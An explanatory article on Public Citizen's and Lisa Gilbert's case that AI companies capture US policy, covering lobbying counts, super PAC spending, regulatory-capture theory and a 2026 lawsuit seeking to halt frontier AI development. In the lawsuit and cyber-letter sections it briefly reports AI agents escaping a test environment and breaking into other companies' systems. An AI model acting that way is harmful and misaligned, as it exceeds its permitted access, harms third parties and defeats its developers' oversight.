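# Lisa Gilbert and Public Citizen on corporate power in AI policy

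## Who Lisa Gilbert is and what Public Citizen argues

Lisa Gilbert is co-president of Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group that lobbies Congress, sues companies and government agencies, and publishes research on corporate influence. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and it counts about 500,000 members and supporters. Public Citizen has long argued that companies with money at stake, such as banks, drug companies and oil producers, distort public policy for their own benefit and harm the public. Since 2023 it has made the same argument about AI. Whether the argument holds for AI depends on the facts about lobbying, election spending and federal policy, and on what counts as distorting policy.

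Gilbert joined Public Citizen in 2010, according to The Hill's *Lobbying World*, and went on to direct Congress Watch, its lobbying division. She had previously worked on campaign finance and government ethics at U.S. PIRG, another public-interest lobby. Public Citizen made her vice president of legislative affairs in March 2017 and executive vice president in 2020. She is now co-president with Robert Weissman. The announcement of that appointment dates from before January 2025, since it refers to Donald Trump as the former president. She has spent much of her career building coalitions, including one that campaigned for the For the People Act, a bill on voting, ethics and political money that passed the House but never became law.

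AI is a late addition to Gilbert's work. Her official biography, Public Citizen's *Lisa Gilbert*, lists government transparency, financial reform, civil justice and consumer protection as her causes and does not mention AI. She has worked on election deepfakes, fabricated audio or video of candidates, which Public Citizen has pressed the Federal Election Commission and state legislatures to restrict. She has signed only a few short statements on AI lobbying and AI money. Her colleagues did most of the research. Rick Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt wrote the group's 2023 report on generative AI, and Mike Tanglis has counted lobbyists. Weissman and J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy, have supplied much of the public comment. The general view is plainly Gilbert's own. When she became co-president, she spoke of a need for "stronger public protections to rein in corporate power", and her colleagues'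 work applies that view to the AI industry.

### Lobbying, election money and preemption

Much of the evidence about AI lobbying comes from lobbying disclosures. Federal law requires paid lobbyists to report every quarter who their client is, which issues they worked on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or say which side they took. A disclosure therefore shows that someone lobbied on AI for a company, but gives much less information about what that person asked for.

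Election spending follows different rules. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. A lower court soon extended that reasoning, which led to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs have to name their donors, but dark money groups, which are nonprofits that spend on politics, do not. If a dark money group gives to a super PAC, the public can see only the nonprofit's name in the super PAC's disclosures. The AI industry's largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, dates from August 2025.

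Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, matters here because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI regulation while several states have begun to write their own. In 2025 supporters of preemption put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Preempting state rules without replacing them with federal ones would give companies that dislike the state rules what amounts to deregulation.

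### What counts as capture

Corporate capture happens when companies shape the public policy that should restrain them, so that it serves them at the public's expense. This is a much stronger charge than influence. Companies know things about their products that legislators don't, so a good law may well rely partly on what companies told its drafters.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss supply the usual scholarly test. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture exists where regulation, in law or in its application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone alleging it has three things to establish:

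- an account of the public interest definite enough that a critic could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Under this test, a policy counts as capture only if the industry caused it; benefiting from it is not enough. If an official believes, without prompting from anyone, that strict AI rules would give China an advantage, the resulting policy is not capture, even if it suits AI companies perfectly. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Some scholars describe cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions through shared backgrounds or deference to its prestige, and those officials would also say they sincerely believed what they were arguing.

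Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose regulatory capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view. The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that capture happened. The same caution applies to any damning remark by an AI executive or lobbyist.

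The public interest is also hard to measure. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests starting from the purposes of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether industry pushed an agency away from them. This works for drugs or aviation, but AI has no comprehensive federal statute to measure against, and Public Citizen's complaint is largely about that absence. The group's critics can reasonably ask how anyone would know what such a law should have contained.

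The remedy for capture is also disputed. The economist George Stigler, who gave capture theory its modern form in 1971, and many of his followers saw capture as a reason to regulate less, because they thought established firms would use the rules to keep competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies a version of this argument to AI, in which hurried lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it and may end up with rules that suit those companies. Public Citizen draws the opposite conclusion and wants stronger rules. Carpenter and Moss give this position some support. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholesale replacement, from weak capture, where industry has weakened regulation that still does net good. They expect weak capture to be common, and the sensible response to it is to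 repair the regulation.

The closest study of AI in particular is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They define capture as any policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Unlike Stigler, most of them feared weak regulation or none, rather than rules that shut out newcomers.

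The experts raised agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. The researchers had shown them a list of mechanisms that included donations, but donations were not among the six channels they raised most often. This counts somewhat against Public Citizen's case to the extent that it rests on election money. But the sample was small, and the finding may be out of date because the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future existed.

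### The argument in three premises

Neither Gilbert nor her colleagues set out their case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from what the group has published.

1. Companies that gain from weak AI rules supply most of the organized pressure on government.
2. Their election money makes politicians heed them.
3. The resulting policy serves the companies against the public's wishes.

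Public Citizen concludes that AI rules need money-in-politics reform as well. Without it, the group argues, the companies would stop Congress from passing rules or water down any it passed.

The group has researched the first premise most. On its website, Public Citizen names Big Tech, along with big banks and their "armies of corporate lobbyists", as a threat to the economy and to democracy. It also promotes its own finding that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. Wei and colleagues open their academic paper with an earlier count by the group. This citation shows that the figures are useful, but it does not independently confirm them.

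On the second premise, the group says that *Citizens United* "flooded our politics with corporate cash", which is a claim about all industries. Applying it to AI requires evidence that the money changes what politicians do. Donors often give to candidates who already agree with them, so a vote for light regulation might have gone the same way without the donation. But if industry money decides which candidates win, the companies have changed policy without changing any politician's mind, and that could satisfy the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

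The third premise is that policy favors the companies and that the public wants something else. Public Citizen holds that government "should work for the public, not corporations or industry", and runs a petition against letting Big Tech write privacy law. Next to its November 2026 announcement of a lawsuit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), it promotes an article headed *Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the main test of the claim about policy. Public opinion is a defensible measure of the public interest, but Carpenter and Moss also mention calculations of economic welfare, and the two measures can give different results.

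Public Citizen petitions to overturn *Citizens United*, which would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, while Gilbert's coalition work has aimed at reform by statute. When Gilbert became co-president, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, looked forward to passing her own Stop Corporate Capture Act with Gilbert's help. That bill concerns how agencies write rules and would, among other things, make companies disclose who paid for research they submit. Election spending is only one way companies influence government. If agenda-setting and expertise matter as much as the interviewed experts thought, limits on campaign money would leave a good deal of corporate influence in place.

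Gilbert is a lobbyist, and Public Citizen notes that The Hill has ranked her among Washington's best. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that activists can capture policy too, for instance by winning more safety than the public would choose to pay for. Because Public Citizen also lobbies, its case against the companies has to rest on what they want and how much they spend to get it.

### From a pause to a lawsuit

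The group made its first big demand on AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. In *Sorry in Advance!*, Claypool and Hunt called for a pause in the spread of generative AI until government safeguards were in place. They sorted the harms into damage to democracy, consumer abuses, inequality, workers' rights and the environment, according to Common Dreams' *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed*. They wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe products, and companies to be required to test their systems before release and accept liability for harm. They also wanted people who lost jobs to AI to share in the productivity gains.

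Claypool and Hunt deliberately distinguished these harms from the fear that AI might kill everyone. An open letter circulating at the time asked for a six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Public Citizen wanted to pause deployment, mostly because of harms already under way. The group attributed those harms to commercial causes and said in a statement that history gives "no reason to believe that corporations can self-regulate away the known risks."

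By late 2026 catastrophic risk had become central to Public Citizen's argument. On November 12 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in the Associated Press story *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new AI models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the request more narrowly, as a halt to further development of the most advanced models.

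California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, because they endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned article on a small news site, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

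- recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors;
- building AI that matches human intelligence in most fields, or surpasses it;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that can get beyond the control of the companies that made them.

A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property. The four groups therefore claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023.

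Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or filed response on November 13, and *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reported no further step four days later. Separately, Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states sued the company in October. After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal.

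Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) connects catastrophic risk to corporate power by quoting AI executives. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. On this reading, the companies are taking a gamble that no government has permitted, in which they would keep the gains and everyone else would share the losses. The plaintiffs insist that no industry has a right to regulate itself in such a dangerous business. Public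 Citizen made much the same argument about chatbots and deepfakes in 2023.

An executive's guess is weak evidence of the real odds, but better evidence that the companies knew of a danger and carried on. The plaintiffs therefore also point to past events, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into another company's platform. An order against five American developers would not bind their foreign competitors, and the Trump administration cites competition with China as its reason for avoiding large-scale regulation. The suit is also separate from the argument about capture, because a judge could grant everything the plaintiffs ask for without finding that any company had lobbied improperly or bought a vote.

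## How many lobbyists work on AI, and what the counts show

Public Citizen's main evidence that companies supply most of the pressure on government over AI is two counts of federal lobbyists. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) covers 2019 to 2023, and Gilbert was one of three colleagues who reviewed it. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. The two reports define "lobbyist" differently, which makes their headline figures hard to compare.

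### How Public Citizen counted

The disclosure form has a fixed list of broad issue areas, such as taxes, health and defense, and a free-text field for describing the work. AI is not on the list, so a lobbyist who worked on it picks another area and mentions AI in the text field. The researchers therefore searched the text of the filings held by the Clerk of the House.

Cheng and Tanglis searched for the terms "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", and removed false matches. They counted lobbyist-client relationships, so a lobbyist hired by both Apple and Oracle would count twice. They also assigned each client to an industry and judged whether it represented corporate interests.

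Tanglis and O'Grady added data centers and a few other terms, such as "large language model", and recounted the earlier years with the new terms included. Their headline figure is the number of AI issue lobbyists, meaning people whose disclosures mention AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centers at least once in the year. About 90 percent of those they found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself. They calculated the share of all federal lobbyists using a total from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.

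A single mention of AI is enough for a lobbyist to be counted, so someone who spent the year on drug prices and raised AI in one meeting counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. The search would also miss a data center company's lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure", or a consultant who represents the industry in the technical proceedings where grid operators and their federal regulator settle electricity rules. Tanglis and O'Grady think their totals are too low because of such omissions.

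### People and relationships

Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 total was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The number of lobbying relationships grew faster than the number of lobbyists.

| Year | AI issue lobbyists (people) | Share of all federal lobbyists | Lobbyist-client relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 1,669 |
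| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 6,110 |

Since 2022, the number of AI issue lobbyists has risen by 168 percent and the number of lobbyist-client relationships by 265 percent. The average lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025, so part of the growth comes from the same people taking on more clients. Growth in the number of lobbyists has slowed, from 66 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025.

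Anyone who compares the two headlines will get the trend wrong. In 2024 Public Citizen announced "more than 3,400 lobbyists" for 2023, and in 2026 it announced more than 3,500 for 2025, which looks like almost no growth in two years. But the earlier figure, 3,410, counts relationships, and the later one counts people. Like for like, the number of people rose from 2,210 to 3,570, an increase of 62 percent. (Cheng and Tanglis had put the 2023 number at 2,136, using their narrower search.)

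This mistake understates the growth, but the opposite mistake is also easy to make. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, correctly gave 3,570 lobbyists for 2025 but wrote a few paragraphs later that the number had reached 6,110. Tanglis and O'Grady clearly explain the difference between the two figures, but they too write that clients "hired" 6,110 lobbyists.

The data center figures contain a smaller error. In the web version, Tanglis and O'Grady put the growth in data center lobbyists since 2022 at "nearly 500 percent" in the key findings and 449 percent in the text. The number rose from 68 to 406, an increase of 497 percent, so only the higher figure matches.

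Much of the growth behind the 26 percent share must come from existing lobbyists taking up AI, or at least listing it on their forms. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of lobbyists who mentioned AI rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so the number who did not mention AI fell by about 1,200. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client now has AI in its business.

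### Who the clients are

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 relationships in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the remaining 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Tanglis and O'Grady classed 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI issue lobbyists as corporate. This is good evidence that business pays for most registered lobbying on AI.

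Public Citizen's premise, though, concerns only companies that gain from weak AI rules, a narrower set than "corporate" covers. Software and services firms, the largest group, had 1,448 relationships. Tanglis and O'Grady call this 30 percent of all AI lobbyists, but it is 24 percent of the 6,110; the higher figure seems to be a share of corporate clients only. They used a classification that puts Meta and Google under media, which understates the tech share. They still conclude that most AI lobbying comes from outside what people usually think of as the tech sector, including from hospitals, banks, retailers, carmakers and arms manufacturers.

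Some of these clients want stricter rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and its chairman, Mitch Glazier, told Bloomberg Government that the group was urging the White House and Congress not to weaken copyright protection. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. A total of corporate clients counts groups like these together with the AI developers they oppose. A bank or a retailer might want light rules for the AI it uses and heavy liability for the firm that sold it.

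Non-corporate lobbying has also grown. Cheng and Tanglis put the corporate share at 85 percent in 2023, which leaves roughly 510 relationships for everyone else. By 2025 the non-corporate number had more than doubled, while the corporate number had grown by about 73 percent, though a change in search terms makes this comparison approximate. The gap between the two still widened, from about 2,400 relationships to about 3,900, and a union or consumer group probably notices that gap more than the percentages.

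### What the lobbying cost

A count of lobbyists leaves out how much clients paid, how many hours the lobbyists worked, which side they took and whether they got what they wanted. Separate spending figures exist, but they are rough.

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Its reporters added up the fees on every outside firm's filing that mentioned AI or one of a long list of related terms, such as robotics and smart glasses. Firms do not have to divide their fees by issue, so the total includes the full fee from a filing that covers taxes, trade and AI, which inflates the figure. The reporters also left out filings by companies that lobby through their own staff, a large omission for a company like Meta or Microsoft. Nobody can tell from these data which error is larger.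 Some consulting is never disclosed. The head of TurbineOne, a defense AI company, described getting help with its AI message from a lobbying firm that is not registered to lobby for it.

Company totals, by contrast, include in-house staff, but they cover every issue a company lobbies on, including taxes, privacy, antitrust and child safety. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* put federal lobbying by eight large tech companies at $71 million in 2025. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia raised their lobbying budgets that year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent slightly less than in 2024 and the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm cut back substantially.

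Lobbying spending continued to rise in 2026. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million in the first half of the year from 11 companies and their trade associations, 10 percent more than a year earlier, in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta led again in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Developers whose whole business is AI still spend little by Big Tech's standards, but their budgets are growing quickly. The news arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent in a year, in *Boom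 in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's totals are higher than Issue One's for the same companies, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one series.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Anthropic has been outspending OpenAI on lobbying, and it has backed federal safety legislation, if not always the version that safety advocates want. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the issues Anthropic lobbied on.

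### Whether lobbying stopped Congress

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." They support this causal claim mainly by observing that lobbying grew while Congress passed nothing of substance. But Congress also passed no comprehensive AI law from 2020 to 2022, when their own table shows that AI lobbying was flat. Public Citizen could reply that hardly anyone was demanding such a law before ChatGPT, and that Congress would have passed one afterward if not for the lobbyists. That may be true, but it can't be established from the number of lobbyists.

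Some of the lobbying is probably a response to policy rather than a cause of it, since companies hire lobbyists when they expect government to act. Cheng and Tanglis attributed the growth in 2023 partly to President Biden's executive order on AI that October. They counted 323 people lobbying the White House in the first quarter of that year and 931 in the fourth.

Testimony from people involved is better evidence. In *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, both lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign a success and pointed to the lack of legislation. Lawmakers have much less commercial reason than lobbyists to say so. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done." Lobbyists spent much of their effort explaining the technology to members and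 their staff, who found that universities and nonprofits could not keep up. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a software trade group, said the lobbyists were "pushing on an open door." This fits what experts told Wei and colleagues about agenda-setting and information. It also suggests that the number of lobbyists may matter less than who Congress relies on for its facts.

Cases in which a particular rule failed would be the most useful evidence. Lawmakers dropped limits on AI chip sales to China from the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, while Nvidia was paying lobbyists to work on the semiconductor trade. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to insert legal immunity for the industry into negotiations over a Senate bill on children's online safety. In contrast, Issue One's *As Washington debates major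 tech and AI policy changes* (2025) reported that eight big tech companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the half-year when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate still removed the moratorium almost unanimously. That defeat does not show that the companies lack the power to stop regulation, because a bill can die at many points and is therefore easier to block than to pass.

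The lack of a law has other explanations. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Bloomberg Government that in a midterm year there is "less appetite to move sweeping legislation" that could look like a victory for the other party. The White House has preferred a hands-off approach, and a president can veto what Congress passes. That preference is partly connected to industry influence, since the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm lobbies heavily on AI, advises Trump. Supporters of regulation also disagree about what it should contain. Public Citizen, for example, wants Congress to reject blanket preemption of state laws, while a bill that Anthropic drafted would override some of them.

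By autumn 2026 Washington was doing rather more about AI than in February. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary White House program for the most advanced models, a bipartisan safety bill called the FRONTIER Act, and Federal Trade Commission subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this amounts to the binding federal law Public Citizen wants. Lobbying very likely contributed to the lack of such a law, but Tanglis and O'Grady have not shown that its effect was as large as "effectively throttled" implies.

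### The August 2026 letter on cyberattacks

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations warned in an open letter that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread within months. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to fund and coordinate the defense of hospitals, water systems and other essential services, and to widen access to defensive AI. It asks AI companies to provide models, money and training, and to make AI agents traceable, but it does not ask for binding rules on the companies that build the models.

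J.B. Branch of Public Citizen responded to the letter in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, saying companies should not release powerful systems, "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation, and then cry for help." Several of the signatories' models had recently broken into other companies' systems during tests. Branch argued that a threat that justifies urgent government action also justifies binding rules and independent oversight of the companies creating it.

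The omission from the letter supports him. His other charge, that the companies spend millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards, is harder to apply to all of them. Branch did not say which bills each company had opposed, and the disclosures would not settle that question. The signatories also included Visa, Mastercard and the security firm CrowdStrike, which have their own reasons to fear attacks.

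Some AI developers have called on governments to regulate them to slow the pace of development, according to the Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), a New York Times report. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. That rule would guard against AI-assisted bioweapons, but the firms that make DNA would bear the burden.

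Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, is a harder case for both sides. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models, including Anthropic's own, and report imminent risks within 72 hours. But the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override California's transparency law for advanced AI. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the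 thresholds.

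## Election money and the super PACs of the AI industry

Gilbert made her main statement on AI election money in August 2025, the week Leading the Future announced itself as a $100 million operation. In Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, she called the crypto industry's 2024 campaign "successful moneyed corporate corruption" and said other tech companies had learned from it that big spending "pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation." It is easy to confirm that AI donors copied crypto, but Public Citizen's argument also depends on the claim that the crypto money worked, which is much harder to establish.

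### What crypto's money achieved

In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, raised a very large sum from a few companies, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked those it considered hostile. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) puts crypto corporations' spending on that year's congressional races at more than $170 million; CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives $200 million for Fairshake. The network took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. In May 2026 a Senate committee advanced the Clarity Act, which The Nation calls the industry's top legislative priority.

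This sequence fits Gilbert's account, but it has other explanations. Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto, and the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Trump also carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might well have lost anyway. Fairshake pointed to a 91 percent win rate in 2024, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such rates mean little because crypto super PACs spread fairly small sums across races their candidates were going to win regardless. This spending rewards loyalty and raises the win rate.

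Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for JD Vance's old Senate seat, and won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. He had a different opponent and the year was far better for Democrats, so comparing the two races is not a clean test of the money's effect, but it does suggest that the national mood mattered more. White found that across all 2026 races, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported losing candidates.

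Election money can also affect politicians who are never its target. If a senator drops a bill for fear of a $10 million attack, there is no election result to study, and White thinks much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress came from this kind of fear. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, expressed a similar view in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). He thought crypto funding had influenced most candidates' positions too much in 2024, and he began giving to candidates who take AI risk seriously because he did not want a repeat. This is one donor's impression, though he has no obvious grudge against crypto. Deterrence is probably the strongest argument for Gilbert's claim, but nobody has measured it.

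### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, quite directly. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Fairshake, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, once Mitt Romney's digital director. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a top donor to Fairshake before it became the largest donor to Leading the Future. In a report that Gilbert gave feedback on, Claypool calls both networks, along with one for online betting, "corporate supremacist", meaning that they put their backers' business interests ahead of either party.

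By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future had reported $75.1 million in contributions. Claypool attributes nearly all of it to two sources: $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Other reports credit $25 million each to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, rather than to the firm. Public Citizen's *Majority of Super PACs in 2026 Election Cycle* (2026), a study from October, found that most super PACs now depend on a single wealthy donor. Leading the Future's dependence on two main sources raises the same concern.

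The network announced a higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by the spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of the gap may be pledges, not all of which were paid. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, Curi reported in October.

Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It has concentrated on crowded primaries in districts that one party is sure to win, where the primary winner can expect to go to Congress. Few people vote in these primaries, and a few hundred thousand dollars can buy a large share of the advertising. In Texas, American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).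 Gober and two other candidates the group helped won Republican nominations. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had supported by the end of June had won their primaries, two had not yet had their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost.

That record has the same weakness as Fairshake's, since a super PAC can choose candidates who are already likely to win. Gober's race is better evidence that the spending affects results, because a candidate in a crowded field who gets half his advertising from one group may well have won the nomination because of that group. The March primaries in Illinois are evidence against it, since AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" there, according to Fortune (2026). The most expensive failure, however, was the crypto groups' $10.3 million attempt to defeat the Senate candidate Juliana Stratton.

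Meta has put its money into state politics, where legislators have been writing AI rules. Claypool said it had spent $65 million through super PACs that oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation. The company funds groups in Texas and California, and funds another with Google for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report. This money doesn't appear in federal filings, and it may go further than Leading the Future's because state races are cheaper than federal ones and attract less attention.

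Leading the Future denies that it opposes all regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", and he pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. But the network supported the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. One of the network's early ads had attacked laws like the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation.

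Vlasto's reply answers critics who accuse the network of wanting no regulation at all, but it is less effective against Gilbert, who spoke of lax regulation. Wanting one national standard is still a respectable position. Brad Carson, who heads the rival group Public First Action, told CNBC that federal preemption would be natural once Congress had a comprehensive approach. The two sides disagree mainly about how strict the federal rules should be. On that question, Leading the Future has promised only a framework that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities, which the sponsor of almost any bill could promise.

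### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that the Public First network, which campaigns for AI safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. Another group, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million supporting him. Estimates of the total range from $21.3 million for the two networks in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) to $27 million in Fortune (2026), depending on which groups are included.

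Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. No AI company had spent heavily to support Lasher. In his victory speech, he told OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Both sides could call the result a failure. The Public First network outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but Bores still lost. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but the winner also wants AI safeguards, so the seat did not move toward lighter regulation. It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the many ads and mailers seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field.

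Molly White argued in the same report that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mostly sending a message to other candidates. If so, the result matters less than what other politicians concluded from it. They could have concluded that writing an AI law attracts an $8 million attack, or that it also attracts $15 million in support. Crypto's targets in 2024 had no defenders with comparable funding.

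### The November results

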